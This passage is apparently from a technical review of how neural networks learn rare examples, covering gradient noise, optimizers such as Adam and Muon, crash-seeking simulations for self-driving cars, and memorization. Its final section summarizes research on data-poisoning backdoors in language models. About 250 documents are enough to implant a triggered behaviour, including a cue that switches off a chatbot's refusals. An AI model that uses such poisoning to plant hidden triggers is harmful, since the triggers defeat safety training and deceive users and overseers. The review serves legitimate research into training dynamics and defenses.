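Their Theorem 1 assumes that the gradients of the common examples average to zero. Both estimates are then correct on average, and the filtered one never has higher variance. Suppose also that the squared size of a gradient is independent of whether the example is rare. If a fraction p of examples are rare, they then contribute only a fraction p of the mean squared gradient, and filtering removes the rest. The ordinary estimate therefore has at least 1/p times the variance of the filtered one, or at least a million times for an event that occurs in one example in a million.

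Liu and Feng describe this as variance that grows exponentially with rarity, but they define rarity as −log₁₀ p, so the growth is proportional to 1/p. More importantly, the theorem is about the ratio of ordinary to filtered variance, which can rise because the filtered variance falls. They conclude that the ordinary variance grows, provided that the filtered variance does not shrink exponentially with rarity. But it does shrink exponentially if the gradients of rare examples have a fixed size, because fewer terms in the filtered sum differ from zero. The ordinary variance then stays about the same as p falls, while the signal gets weaker. The condition makes more sense for the accident penalties above, which have to increase as accidents become rarer.

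### How much of the noise comes from common examples

Liu and Feng do not separate the noise that rare examples create by arriving at random from the noise that common examples add, but a short calculation does. Suppose that every rare example has gradient g along some direction, and that the gradients of common examples along it average to zero with standard deviation s. The average gradient is pg, and the variance of the batch gradient is about (pg² + s²)/n. Dividing the square of the average by this variance gives a signal-to-noise ratio of

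np²g² / (pg² + s²)

For batches of n = 1,000, with p = 0.0001 and g = 1, the results are:

| Noise from common examples (s) | Signal-to-noise ratio of one step | Steps until the ratio reaches 1 | Rare examples seen by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | about 1,000 | about 100 |
| 1 | 0.00001 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

Nearly all the harm comes from the common examples. With s = 0, the ordinary and filtered estimates are identical, so discarding common examples does not help. With s = 1, which matches Liu and Feng's independence assumption, a rare example contributes 0.001 to the gradient of its batch, while the other examples add a random error of about 0.032. The rare example still affects the gradient, but its effect is too small to detect in a single step.

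The last two columns assume that the learning rate is small enough for the gradients to stay roughly constant over the steps counted. The noise then eventually averages out, because the accumulated error grows only with the square root of the number of steps. If rare examples become ten times rarer, averaging out the noise takes ten times as much data when s = 0, but a hundred times as much when s = 1. A short fine-tuning run could easily end before that happens. After 100,000 examples with s = 1, only about ten have been rare ones, and their combined push is about 3% of the typical random movement along the same direction.

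### Training only on critical moments

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) used the filtered estimate in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained the simulated traffic around a self-driving car, not the car itself, to cause crashes so that testers could find the car's weaknesses faster.

Feng and colleagues' method discards every state in which no available action would change the expected outcome. These states still produce gradients in ordinary training, because the final reward multiplies the gradient term for every step of an episode. In one simulated crash, a vehicle cut in front of the car and forced it to brake, and 2.8 seconds later another vehicle changed lanes and caused the crash. Ordinary policy-gradient training would also reinforce whatever the vehicles happened to do in the 28 steps between, although none of it mattered. These updates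 cancel on average, because making one action more likely makes the others less likely and all of them lead to the same expected outcome, so these states meet Liu and Feng's zero-average condition exactly. In practice, Feng and colleagues identify the critical states to keep using an approximate measure of the risk of a crash within about a second.

In the first experiment, a network controlled the eight vehicles nearest to the car on a 400-meter stretch of three-lane highway. Every 0.1 seconds it chose one of 33 actions for each vehicle, and it earned a reward of 20 if the car crashed and nothing otherwise. The dense method discarded 80.5% of the episodes completely and 99.3% of all steps. Trained on the remaining data, the network learned to raise the crash rate, while the same algorithm made no progress when trained on all the data.

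Feng and colleagues infer that filtering removed about 99.3% of the gradient variance. They calculate this figure solely from the share of steps removed, using their version of Theorem 1, so it depends on the independence assumption. They consider that assumption valid early in training, when the network's outputs are still nearly random.

The experiment is good evidence that filtering works, but it does not show that filtering works by reducing noise. Removing 99.3% of the steps also makes critical steps about 140 times as frequent in the remaining data. In addition, linking critical states directly lets the reward from a crash reach earlier decisions in fewer steps. This matters because the algorithm estimates the value of each state partly from the estimated value of later ones, and most of these estimates are random at first. A better test would be to train the ordinary algorithm with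 batches about 140 times larger, which would reduce its noise by a similar amount without either of these changes.

The second experiment measured how often a car crashes. Feng and colleagues trained the traffic to make dangerous maneuvers more often, then weighted each crash by how likely it would have been in normal traffic. On a simulated two-lane highway, this cut the number of tests needed for a reasonably precise crash rate from 190 million to 91,000. When they tested a real car against virtual traffic on two tracks, they needed about 156 and 117 tests instead of more than 20 million, though they simplified the traffic model for those trials. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, report a similar gain in a small grid world. Estimating a failure probability of about 0.004 took around 19,300 episodes with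 ordinary sampling and 552 when the simulation learned to seek out failures. These gains show that random sampling is a poor way to measure rare failures, which matters for testing chatbots as well as cars. But they provide little evidence about whether noise stops a network from learning, because the policy under test does not change.

Feng and colleagues also found a problem specific to learning from one's own actions. When the traffic policy collected its own training data, the resulting test underestimated the crash rate, because a policy can't learn about crashes caused by dangerous maneuvers it never tries. They instead collected data with a fixed policy that made a dangerous maneuver 1% of the time. Liu and Feng describe a related difficulty in training the car itself, which produces fewer of the events it needs to learn from as it gets safer.

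### Later results with cars

More recent work applies similar ideas to the car. University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026) reports that training on a mixture of crashes and near misses improved a vehicle's safety performance by 90% in tests at the university's Mcity track, but it does not define the safety measure. In simulation, near misses are about a thousand times as common as crashes, so including them provides far more data as well as a less noisy gradient. In a 2022 preprint of the curse-of-rarity article, Liu and Feng warned that training on crashes alone may fail because the car also needs to learn from crashes it avoided.

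In the same announcement, Henry Liu describes a "seesaw problem," in which training a car to fix one weakness later exposes another. That sounds more like conflict between examples than noise, and a less noisy gradient estimate might not solve it.

Guan and Li (2026) argue in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* that developers should select individual states instead of whole dangerous scenarios. A scenario that ends in a crash usually contains moments that the car already handles well, and may contain others in which no action could prevent the crash. Their method leaves the original network unchanged and trains an additional branch to correct its actions only in states where the car would otherwise crash but could still recover. In simulations of 1,708 urban driving scenarios, this reduced safety incidents by 48%. The result supports careful selection,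 but it cannot show whether noise from common examples would have prevented the original network from learning the corrections, because that network was not trained on them.

### When every example comes with its answer

The argument is weaker for supervised training, where the learner does not have to find the right action by chance. Suppose a chatbot refuses the poison request disguised as a museum catalogue entry with probability q = 0.001, and let z be the log-odds of refusing, log(q/(1 − q)). A supervised example of the correct refusal raises z with a gradient of 1 − q, or 0.999. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for refusing and 0 for complying gives an average gradient of only q(1 − q), or about 0.001. If one prompt in a thousand is such a request, the chatbot goes through about a million prompts before its first rewarded refusal, while a supervised learner is shown a correct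 refusal after about a thousand.

Even this difference is not mainly due to noise. Suppose the developer instead gives a reward of 0 for refusing and −1 for complying. The average push is still q(1 − q), but almost every attempt now contributes the same push of 0.001, so there is hardly any noise. The chatbot still learns slowly at first because the average gradient is small. Popular reinforcement learning algorithms may slow learning further by clipping updates on unlikely tokens.

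Supervised training does not remove the noise from common examples, so the signal-to-noise calculation still applies. However, the two assumptions behind the factor of 1/p tend to hold at different times. Common and rare examples are most likely to have gradients of similar size at the start of training, as Liu and Feng say. But the network has not yet learned from the common examples then, so their average gradient is large. That average approaches zero once the network has learned what it can from them, and by then their individual gradients have usually shrunk too. A language model never fits its text perfectly, so some noise remains, and the harm depends on how much of it lies along the directions needed to learn from rare examples.

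Shuffling a fixed data set also helps, because the sampling noise then largely cancels over each epoch. Reinforcement learning usually generates new data as the policy changes, so it has no fixed data set over which the noise could cancel.

Filtering is also riskier in supervised training. Discarding common examples avoids bias only if their gradients average to zero, and that may stop being true as soon as training on the rare examples changes the parameters. A chatbot trained only on the dangerous catalogue requests might learn to refuse every catalogue entry, because its training data would contain no harmless ones to correct it. Resampling, which shows the rare examples more often but keeps the common ones, is less drastic.

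Liu and Feng point out that in supervised tasks such as recognizing objects on the road, common cases can outnumber safety-critical ones by more than a million to one, while existing rebalancing methods usually handle ratios below a thousand to one. At a million to one, a data set of a million images contains about one critical example. Full-batch training would remove the gradient noise, but the network would still have only that one example to learn from.

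## The case that low frequency, not noise, slows learning

A rare group can lag behind even when every step uses all the data, which eliminates gradient noise. Each group contributes to the average gradient in proportion to its share of the data, and plain gradient descent applies one learning rate to the whole sum.

### How the delay arises

Kunstner and colleagues illustrate the effect with a deliberately simple problem. Each group has its own parameter w and a loss of w²/2, so w is also the group's error. Let α be the learning rate and π the group's share of the data (η and p in the earlier sections). The group adds πw²/2 to the average loss, and the gradient of that term is πw. One step therefore gives

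new w = w − απw = (1 − απ)w

and after t steps the error is (1 − απ)^t times its starting value. With α = 1, a group that makes up half the data halves its error in a single step. A group with π = 0.001 needs about 693 steps to do the same, and about 4,600 to reduce its error to 1%.

The common group limits how much a higher learning rate can help. If that group makes up half the data, training diverges for any α above 4. Just below that limit, the rare group still needs about 173 steps to halve its error. Drawing batches independently doesn't change the average speed of learning in this problem, because their gradients are unbiased.

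The delay is more severe with cross-entropy loss. Kunstner and colleagues prove that, when each class has a separate input and the steps are very small, the loss on a class falls as 1/(πt) under gradient descent, where π is the class's frequency and t is training time. A class that is a thousand times rarer therefore takes a thousand times as long to reach the same low loss. They compare this with sign descent, a simplified form of Adam that moves every parameter by a fixed amount in a direction set by the sign of its gradient. Multiplying a gradient by π does not change its sign, so sign descent reduces the loss on every class at the same exponential rate.

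Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the kth most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/k. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words that followed the law exactly, the 500 most common words would make up about 60% of the text, and the other 49,500 the remaining 40%. Under this heavy-tailed class imbalance, rare words together make up enough of the text that learning them slowly also slows the fall of the average loss.

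### Experiments without gradient noise

Kunstner and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They sorted the possible next tokens by frequency and split them into ten groups, each covering about 10% of the text. SGD made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam made progress on all ten. After 15,000 steps of SGD, the loss on the rarest tenth was still higher than before training began. A network can quickly lower its average loss by giving common tokens more probability everywhere, which leaves less for the rare ones. The same gap between optimizers appeared on text the model had not trained on.

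This run had some gradient noise, but its batches were large, with 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens each. A token that made up one in 100,000 would appear about five times in a typical batch. To remove the noise completely, Kunstner and colleagues used smaller problems, where they could train on the full data set at every step.

The clearest of these used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with ten classes of about 5,000 images each. Kunstner and colleagues added 10,240 new classes of five images each by copying existing digits and drawing a small barcode in the corner. The network had to identify both the digit and the barcode. Half of the images then belonged to the new classes, each about a thousand times rarer than an original class. Full-batch gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half, whereas full-batch Adam made progress on both halves. Full-batch training has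 no gradient noise, so noise cannot have caused this failure.

In a control experiment, they trained the same network on the barcoded images alone. Both optimizers reached negligible error within 200 steps, so the new images were not especially hard to learn. The control also helps clarify what "low frequency" has to mean. Each barcoded class made up about one image in 10,000 in the control and one in 20,000 in the mixed data. Halving a class's share should only double its learning time, yet gradient descent fit these classes quickly in the control and stalled on them in the mixed data.

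The limit on the learning rate could explain the difference. When all classes are equally rare, a high learning rate can compensate for their small shares. When ten classes are much more common, such a high rate would make training on them unstable. By this reasoning, a model learns a group slowly when that group is much rarer than others trained at the same learning rate, whatever its absolute share.

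Conflict with the ordinary digits may also have contributed to the delay. A barcoded 3 looks almost identical to an ordinary 3 but needs a different label, so training on the ordinary digits initially pushes the network toward the wrong answer. The experiment rules out noise as a necessary cause of the delay, but it does not separate the effect of low frequency from that of conflict.

Kunstner and colleagues also tested which part of Adam helps. To see whether Adam helps simply by taking larger steps when gradients are small, they tried normalized gradient descent, which rescales the whole gradient to a fixed length. This helped somewhat, but much less than sign descent, which performed about as well as Adam. Normalization doesn't change the size of a rare class's part of the step relative to a common class's, while sign descent makes the two equal. Giving rare classes more weight in the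 loss also improved SGD, which is further evidence that the imbalance itself was slowing learning.

### When imbalance is harmless

Kunstner and colleagues point out that gradient descent fits all classes quickly, including rare ones, if the inputs are nearly orthogonal, meaning that they share almost no features. They demonstrated this with a linear classifier on random inputs. When the inputs had a mean of one, so that they all overlapped, the rare classes lagged. When the mean was zero and there were more dimensions than examples, the inputs were almost orthogonal and the lag disappeared.

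Learning one common example normally improves predictions for others in its class. If 5,000 images of a digit share features, a step that improves the prediction for one improves it for the others, so the class benefits from 5,000 small gradient contributions in a similar direction. If no two examples share anything, each depends on its own contribution, which is 1/N of the average gradient whether its class is common or rare. The model then learns all classes at the same speed.

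Overlap between rare and common examples can also help the rare ones if both need similar outputs, as a disguised poison request and an ordinary harmful request do. The delay should be worst for a rare group that must rely on its own examples while common groups reinforce themselves. Kunstner and colleagues consider overlapping inputs the more realistic assumption for language models, because the internal representations of different tokens tend to align, especially in deeper layers.

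Even severe delays eventually end in these problems. In a small linear example, full-batch gradient descent took about 1,000 steps to bring the loss on the rarest classes below its starting value, but by step 10,000 it had reduced the loss on every class. Kunstner and colleagues describe the difference between gradient descent and Adam as mainly an effect of early training, although this early period can be long for a large model, and single-pass training may run out of data before it ends.

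### From rare words to rare requests

The rare classes in these experiments are outputs, whereas a refusal usually consists of common words and only the request is unusual. This difference affects how much Adam can help. Each token has its own row of parameters in a language model's output layer, so Adam can take relatively large steps in a rare token's row. An unusual kind of request probably has no parameters of its own. In that case, common examples determine most of the running average by which Adam divides, so Adam does little to increase the rare examples' share of the gradient.

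*Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this problem in a model that stores question–answer pairs in a single matrix. If each pair had its own entry, sign descent would learn rare pairs as fast as common ones. In general, though, pairs share many entries. The common pairs then determine most of the signs, and the updates may not move the rare pairs toward their correct answers. In simulations with 100 pairs, sign descent failed to learn the rarest ones and its loss oscillated at a high level. Kunstner and colleagues suggest that Adam might also help with rare sentences or rules inside a network, but they did not test this.

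### Muon

Muon, which many developers now use for the weight matrices inside a language model, deals with shared parameters more directly. A matrix gradient G can be written as a sum of patterns,

G = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

in which each pattern links an input direction v to an output direction u. The directions are orthogonal to one another, and the number s, called a singular value, measures the strength of a pattern. Muon sets every nonzero singular value to 1 before taking the step. If a common fact produces a pattern of strength 0.5 and a rare fact produces one of strength 0.0005, gradient descent moves a thousand times as far along the first, while Muon moves equally far along both. In practice, Muon applies this operation to a running average of gradients, and it uses a few matrix multiplications to approximate the result.

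Li and colleagues prove that Muon's update removes the effect of frequency in their model if the questions and answers are orthogonal. Under full-batch gradient descent, the loss on a question-answer pair with frequency p falls as 1/(pt), the same law that Kunstner and colleagues found. Under Muon without the running average, the loss falls exponentially, at almost the same rate for every pair.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, tested Muon on a language model with 160 million parameters. They generated short biographies of fictional people and trained the model to answer questions about facts such as a person's birthplace or employer. The training data contained 196,608 question–answer pairs for the most common person but only six for each of the 16,384 rarest. The table gives the share of answers whose first token was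 correct:

| Training pairs per person | Steps | Muon | Adam | SGD with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 2,000 | 85% | 31% | 16% |
| 96 | 5,000 | 100% | 94% | 31% |
| 96 | 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 42% |
| 24 | 2,000 | 39% | 15% | 12% |
| 24 | 5,000 | 96% | 30% | 15% |
| 24 | 10,000 | 100% | 89% | 29% |
| 6 | 2,000 | 14% | 9% | 8% |
| 6 | 5,000 | 32% | 11% | 8% |
| 6 | 10,000 | 98% | 26% | 13% |

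The differences are very large for the rarest people. The data and model were the same in each column, so low frequency did not prevent the model from storing these facts. Most of Muon's benefit came from the parts of the network that are thought to store knowledge. When Wang and colleagues used Muon only for the feed-forward layers and the matrices that carry information out of the attention layers, accuracy on the rarest people was still 95%, compared with 29% when they used it only for the matrices that determine where the model attends.

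Training with Muon still took longer for people who appeared less often. It reached 85% after 2,000 steps for people with 96 pairs, 96% after 5,000 steps for those with 24, and 98% after 10,000 steps for those with six. Each fourfold drop in frequency roughly doubled the training time. One likely reason is that the theory uses the average gradient over all the data, while real training uses batches. If a person does not appear in a batch, that batch's gradient contains no pattern for that person that Muon could strengthen. The theory also gives each fact its own direction, which is impossible when a model has more facts to store than dimensions.

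Other comparisons between Muon and Adam are less one-sided. In *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy on new examples. They compared Muon with two simpler optimizers, one that rescales the whole step to a fixed length and one that uses only the signs of the gradient's entries. On versions of the CIFAR image sets in which some classes had 20 times as many images as others, Muon did better than both on the small classes, especially early in training. In a data set of colored digits where 99% of the training images showed a digit in its usual color, Muon learned to recognize digits in an unusual color sooner than the same two optimizers. It also learned rare tokens in simple children's stories faster than both Adam and SGD.

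When Vasudeva and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models, Adam did as well as Muon or better in worst-group accuracy on two standard tests. Muon and Adam were about equal on CelebA, where the model must identify the hair color of people in photographs and gender is a misleading clue. Adam was slightly better on MultiNLI, where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, and words such as "not" are a misleading clue. Vasudeva and colleagues searched broadly over training settings for every optimizer, so their comparison is fairer than an experiment by Li and colleagues in which Muon beat AdamW on rare digits. Li and colleagues used the same learning rate for all optimizers, and a rate that suits one may be poor for another.

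Vasudeva and colleagues also prove that, in their linear model, gradient descent and a simplified Muon eventually reach the same solution. Gradient descent learns the strongest patterns in the data first, while the simplified Muon learns all patterns at the same speed until each is fully learned. The simplified Muon's advantage on rare classes therefore exists only if training stops early.

Learning rare examples is probably not the only reason Muon works well. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Muon Outperforms Adam*, compared Muon with Adam at points where their models had the same validation loss. The two optimizers' steps were similar in length and followed the gradient about equally well, but the curvature along Adam's steps was 1.76 times as high on average, which canceled more of the improvement. In a small model trained on artificial text, this curvature gap grew from 0.63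 to 1.13 (in units of Muon's curvature on the least imbalanced data) as the token frequencies became more unequal. More than half of the 1.13 gap was therefore present before the experimenters added any imbalance. Huang (2026), in *Muon as a Residual Connection*, lists several further explanations and adds another.

### Where gradient noise returns

Adam's advantage on rare classes depends on the batch size, and here noise does matter. The following estimate is a rough calculation that does not come from the papers above. Suppose that a parameter receives gradient g from each rare example and zero from every common one, and that Adam averages squared gradients over a long period. The mean batch gradient is pg. Its mean square is approximately

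p²g² + pg²/B

The second term is gradient noise, which arises because the number of rare examples varies from batch to batch. Adam divides by the square root of the whole expression, so its mean step is

√(pB / (1 + pB))

of full size, where a full-size step is what a parameter gets if every example pushes it equally hard. With p = 0.001, the results are:

| Batch size | Rare examples per batch (pB) | Mean step with Adam | Mean step with SGD |
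|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 30% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 71% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 95% | 0.1% |

When pB is well above 1, Adam almost eliminates the effect of frequency, as it did in the full-batch experiments. When pB is well below 1, the mean step is proportional to the square root of p, so rare groups fall behind common ones, though much less than under SGD. *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) gives a bound on a rare token's mean squared gradient that has one term proportional to q/B and another proportional to q², where q is the token's frequency. The ratio of these terms depends on qB, just as the ratio in the estimate depends on pB.

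The estimate is optimistic for a parameter that common examples also use. If their gradients average to zero but are typically as large as g, they add g²/B to the mean square, and the mean step falls to about 1% of full size with batches of 100 and 10% with batches of 10,000. The same noise from common examples obscured rare events in the reinforcement learning calculations.

With small batches, a rare group can fall behind the common groups without learning less from the same data, because the extra steps speed up learning for the common groups. One step on a batch of 100 uses as much data as 100 steps on single examples. A common rule for Adam scales the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, which makes each single-example step a tenth as long. In the first table row, the rare group's parameter then moves 0.32 of a full step in total, about the same as the 0.30 it moves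 with the larger batch. A parameter that every example pushes moves ten full steps instead of one.

### How long Adam remembers

The estimate also assumes that rare examples appear several times within Adam's averaging window, which is about 1/(1 − β₂) steps long, where β₂ is one of Adam's settings. With β₂ = 0.95, a common choice for language models, the window is 20 steps. If p = 0.001 and B = 1, a rare example appears about once every 1,000 steps, by which time the previous one contributes almost nothing to the average. The mean step (ignoring momentum) is then about 0.45% of full size instead of 3.2%, and it is proportional to p again, as with SGD.

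A short window can also bias what the model finally learns. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) analyzes the score a language model gives a rare token. The score gets a large upward push when the token appears in a batch and a small downward push when it doesn't. Under SGD, these pushes balance when the predicted probability equals the token's true frequency. Adam's denominator is largest just after the token appears, which shrinks the upward push. The denominator then falls during the long gap, which enlarges the later downward pushes. As a result, the pushes balance at a probability below the true frequency. Reddi and colleagues' one-parameter example fails for the same reason.

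Kar proves this for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, when the token appears at regular intervals. The size of the bias depends on

κ = (1 − β₂) / (qB)

which is the average gap between appearances divided by the length of the window. At κ = 1, the model gives the token about 77% of its true frequency, and at κ = 10 only about 3%. A lower learning rate does not help, because it shrinks the upward and downward pushes equally. With random arrivals, the bias is worse for large κ. In a simulation with κ near 5, the predicted probability was about 3% of the true frequency, compared with 22% in the formula. For κ between about 0.2 and 1, however, the simulated model slightly overestimated the tokens.

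Sign descent does even worse with small batches. Kar proves that it steadily lowers the score of any token that appears in fewer than half of the batches, however small the token's probability already is. Its success in Kunstner and colleagues' full-batch experiments, where it treated rare and common classes equally, therefore does not carry over to small batches.

These biases matter mostly for small batches. With β₂ = 0.95 and batches of 4,096 tokens, κ exceeds 1 for any token rarer than about one in 80,000. With the 25-million-token batches that some developers use for pretraining, the threshold is about one in 500 million. A short fine-tuning run with small batches is more susceptible to these biases.

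Experiments on ordinary language models suggest that a suitable window removes much of the problem. In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) propose keeping Adam's memory constant in tokens, which means raising β₂ as the batch shrinks. When they reduced the batch from 512 sequences to one, they raised β₂ from 0.95 to 0.9999. This rule leaves κ unchanged because it lengthens the window by the same factor as the gap between appearances. With it, a version of GPT-2 reached about the same lowest loss at both batch sizes. They also cite an earlier finding that raising β₂ during training improves the representations of rare tokens.

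Marek and colleagues also trained a smaller model on 600 million tokens, using batches of between one and 4,096 sequences. Adam, SGD and two other optimizers all did best with the smallest batches, where SGD did almost as well as Adam. The frequency account could explain this, because a run with the largest batches has fewer than 300 steps, while a run with single sequences has more than a million. The formula (1 − απ)^t gives the share of a group's error that remains after t steps, where π is the group's share of the data. With α = 1, a group that makes up one in 100,000 examples loses only 0.3% of its error in 300 steps and almost all of it in a million. Marek and colleagues give a different explanation: large batches require large steps, which are harder to get right.

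Either way, the result makes it unlikely that small-batch noise seriously harms learning of rare tokens as a whole. Together, these tokens make up so much of ordinary text that a widespread failure to learn them would raise the average loss. Marek and colleagues did not measure loss separately by token frequency, however, so they could have missed slow learning in a single rare group.

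## The case that networks learn rare examples readily

Networks often fit training examples that occur only once, which would be surprising if gradient noise or low frequency seriously hindered ordinary training. Feldman argues that classifiers must fit such examples to be accurate when their data contain many rare kinds of example.

### Why accuracy requires memorization

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. Images labeled "bird", for example, include many species photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few subpopulations are common, and a long tail of others are rare. The main assumption is that a classifier will often misclassify members of a subpopulation until it has trained on at least one of them.

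In a training set of n examples, many subpopulations will have exactly one member. Some of these subpopulations are so rare that another member will almost never appear, so fitting the example brings almost no benefit. Others make up about 1/n of all data, and fitting their one example can improve accuracy on every later member. A single example doesn't show how common its subpopulation is, so a classifier that ignores the useless examples will ignore useful ones too.

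To put a number on the cost, Feldman proves that

error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (expected number of single examples not fitted)

where

τ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

and α is the frequency of a subpopulation. The chance that a subpopulation appears exactly once in n draws is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹. This means that τ is simply the average frequency of a subpopulation, given that it appeared once.

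In one illustration, the frequencies of 50,000 subpopulations follow Zipf's law and the training set has n = 50,000 examples. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones from their subpopulation in the training set, and each of these that the classifier does not fit adds at least 0.47/n to its expected error. With ten equally common classes, even the best classifier has an error of about 15%, because some subpopulations do not appear in the training set at all. A classifier that fitted none of these lone examples would have an error about 7 percentage points higher.

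The argument extends to some wrong labels. If an image resembles no others in the data, its label is the best evidence available, and fitting it helps on average as long as that label is more likely to be correct than any other. But when the data contain many similar images with correct labels, fitting a wrong label can only do harm.

The theorem describes what an accurate classifier must do but doesn't establish whether SGD does it. It also concerns the total error over the tail, which can stay low, as the average loss can, while a chatbot mishandles one dangerous kind of request every time. Fitting one member of a subpopulation helps with the others only if the network's predictions for them are linked, a condition Feldman calls coupling. Coupling holds for some linear classifiers when the subpopulations are distinct enough, and Feldman considers it likely for deep networks.

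### Removing memorized examples

The first direct test of the theory used image classifiers that are now old. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimated how much each training image affected a network's predictions. Retraining without each image in turn would have taken millions of runs, so they trained 2,000 networks on random subsets of ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labeled photographs, and 4,000 on random subsets of CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 small training images in 100 classes. Each subset contained 70% of the data. For every image, they compared the networks trained with it to those trained without it.

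For about 32% of ImageNet images, training on the image raised the chance of classifying it correctly by at least 30 percentage points. Removing these memorized images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6. The memorized images were therefore more useful than average, even though some were mislabeled or highly ambiguous.

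Feldman and Zhang tested the theory more precisely in a second experiment, on CIFAR-100. They found 1,015 pairs in which memorizing a training image clearly improved accuracy on a particular test image of the same class. When they retrained the network without the training images in these pairs, which made up at most 2% of the data, test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Nearly all of the loss came from the 888 test images in the pairs, on which accuracy fell from 72% to 45%. Of these test images, 774 depended strongly on only one training image, as the theory predicts for subpopulations with a single member.

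Some of the pairs were near-duplicates or came from the same series of photographs, so CIFAR-100 overstates the benefit of memorization. But more than 80% of the pairs had weaker links, and most of those showed different scenes that looked very similar. Memorizing an image therefore helped with others that closely resembled it. The experiment did not test whether it also helped with less similar images.

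These results count against the strongest version of the noise argument. The CIFAR-100 networks were trained in the ordinary way, with small batches, and still memorized about 18,000 of the 50,000 images by a slightly looser standard. But the networks saw every image many times, so the results are much weaker evidence about single-pass training.

### Suppressing memorization

A more recent experiment interfered with memorization during training. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) gave each training image a random label in addition to its real one. They added a small output layer to predict the random label from the network's internal representation of the image. Because the random labels are unrelated to what the images show, the layer can predict them only if the representation retains details of individual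 images. When the network was a vision transformer, a modern type of image classifier, trained on ImageNet, the layer eventually predicted about 70% of the random labels.

Becker and colleagues then penalized the rest of the network whenever this layer succeeded. On the full ImageNet data, suppressing memorization raised test accuracy by 1.5 points to 68.5%. On ImageNet-LT, a version in which many classes have few training images, the network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 images, while classes with more images improved only in some cases. So memorization was most useful where data were scarce, as Feldman argues.

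The penalty may also directly reduce learning of small classes. A network that recognizes a class of ten images but cannot tell them apart can still guess each image's random label with a probability of one in ten, compared with about one in 1,000 for a class of 1,000 images. The penalty therefore discourages the network from recognizing small classes, even if it memorizes no individual image. This makes the experiment weaker evidence that rare classes need memorization.

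The two studies also measure different things. On CIFAR-100, Becker and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.08) between their measure and Feldman and Zhang's scores. Two near-identical images get low scores from Feldman and Zhang because a network can classify either one after training on the other, but it may still store details of both. A survey by Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, warns against confusing the different things researchers call the "long tail": rare classes, atypical examples within a class and mislabeled data. A method that suppresses one may damage another. For example, training methods that protect privacy by limiting memorization can also discard valid but atypical examples.

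### Combining features seen only once

Memorization would be more useful if a network could apply what it had memorized to new situations. *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) proves that this is possible in a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of features. Each example has only a few features, some common and some rare.

Suppose a training example contains several common features and one rare one. Other examples determine the weights of the common features, so the rest of the output must come from the rare feature, and this one example is enough to find its weight. The method fails if two rare features occur only together, but when feature frequencies fall off quickly enough, most examples contain at most one rare feature. The model can then predict the output for combinations of rare features that never appeared together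 in training. If the training labels contain random errors with variance σ², the prediction for a combination of t features seen once each has an expected squared error of at most about σ²t, because the error in each feature's one example carries over to its weight.

A linear model combines features automatically. To test whether neural networks can do the same, Zhou and colleagues trained image classifiers to add three handwritten digits, with 9 the rarest. A network that processed each digit separately and then combined the results did well on new combinations containing a 9, but a network that received all three digits as one image did much worse. The researchers also included handwritten characters from other alphabets, each kind appearing exactly once in training. The network that processed inputs separately could handle two of these characters together, but only if it had memorized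 the training data. Strong weight decay, which keeps parameters small, prevented that memorization.

A chatbot might likewise learn what requests for poison and catalogue entries look like, then recognize a request for poison written as a catalogue entry the first time it sees one. But the design of the successful networks already separated the input into the parts that mattered, whereas a disguised request arrives as a single text and the model has to learn to find the parts.

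### Number of examples or share of the data

Researchers have asked whether how well language models learn rare examples depends on the number of those examples or on their share of the data. The low-frequency account does not necessarily predict that share matters. In the one-parameter problem of Kunstner and colleagues, a group with share π has about e^(−απt) of its initial error left after t steps with learning rate α. With batches of B examples, πt is the number of rare examples seen so far divided by B, so if the learning rate and batch size are fixed, the fraction of error left depends only on how many rare examples the model has seen. Adding common data makes training longer but does not change how well the model has learned the rare group by the end.

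Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found this pattern on a large scale in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They studied backdoors, which are behaviors that a model shows only in response to a particular cue. In their main experiment, the behavior was to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. They trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more text. Models of every size learned the behavior from 250 documents that taught it, but none learned it from 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

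Souly and colleagues found similar results in fine-tuning, a later stage of training. They trained a chatbot to refuse harmful requests except when a cue was present. Increasing the other training data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how well the chatbot learned the exception.

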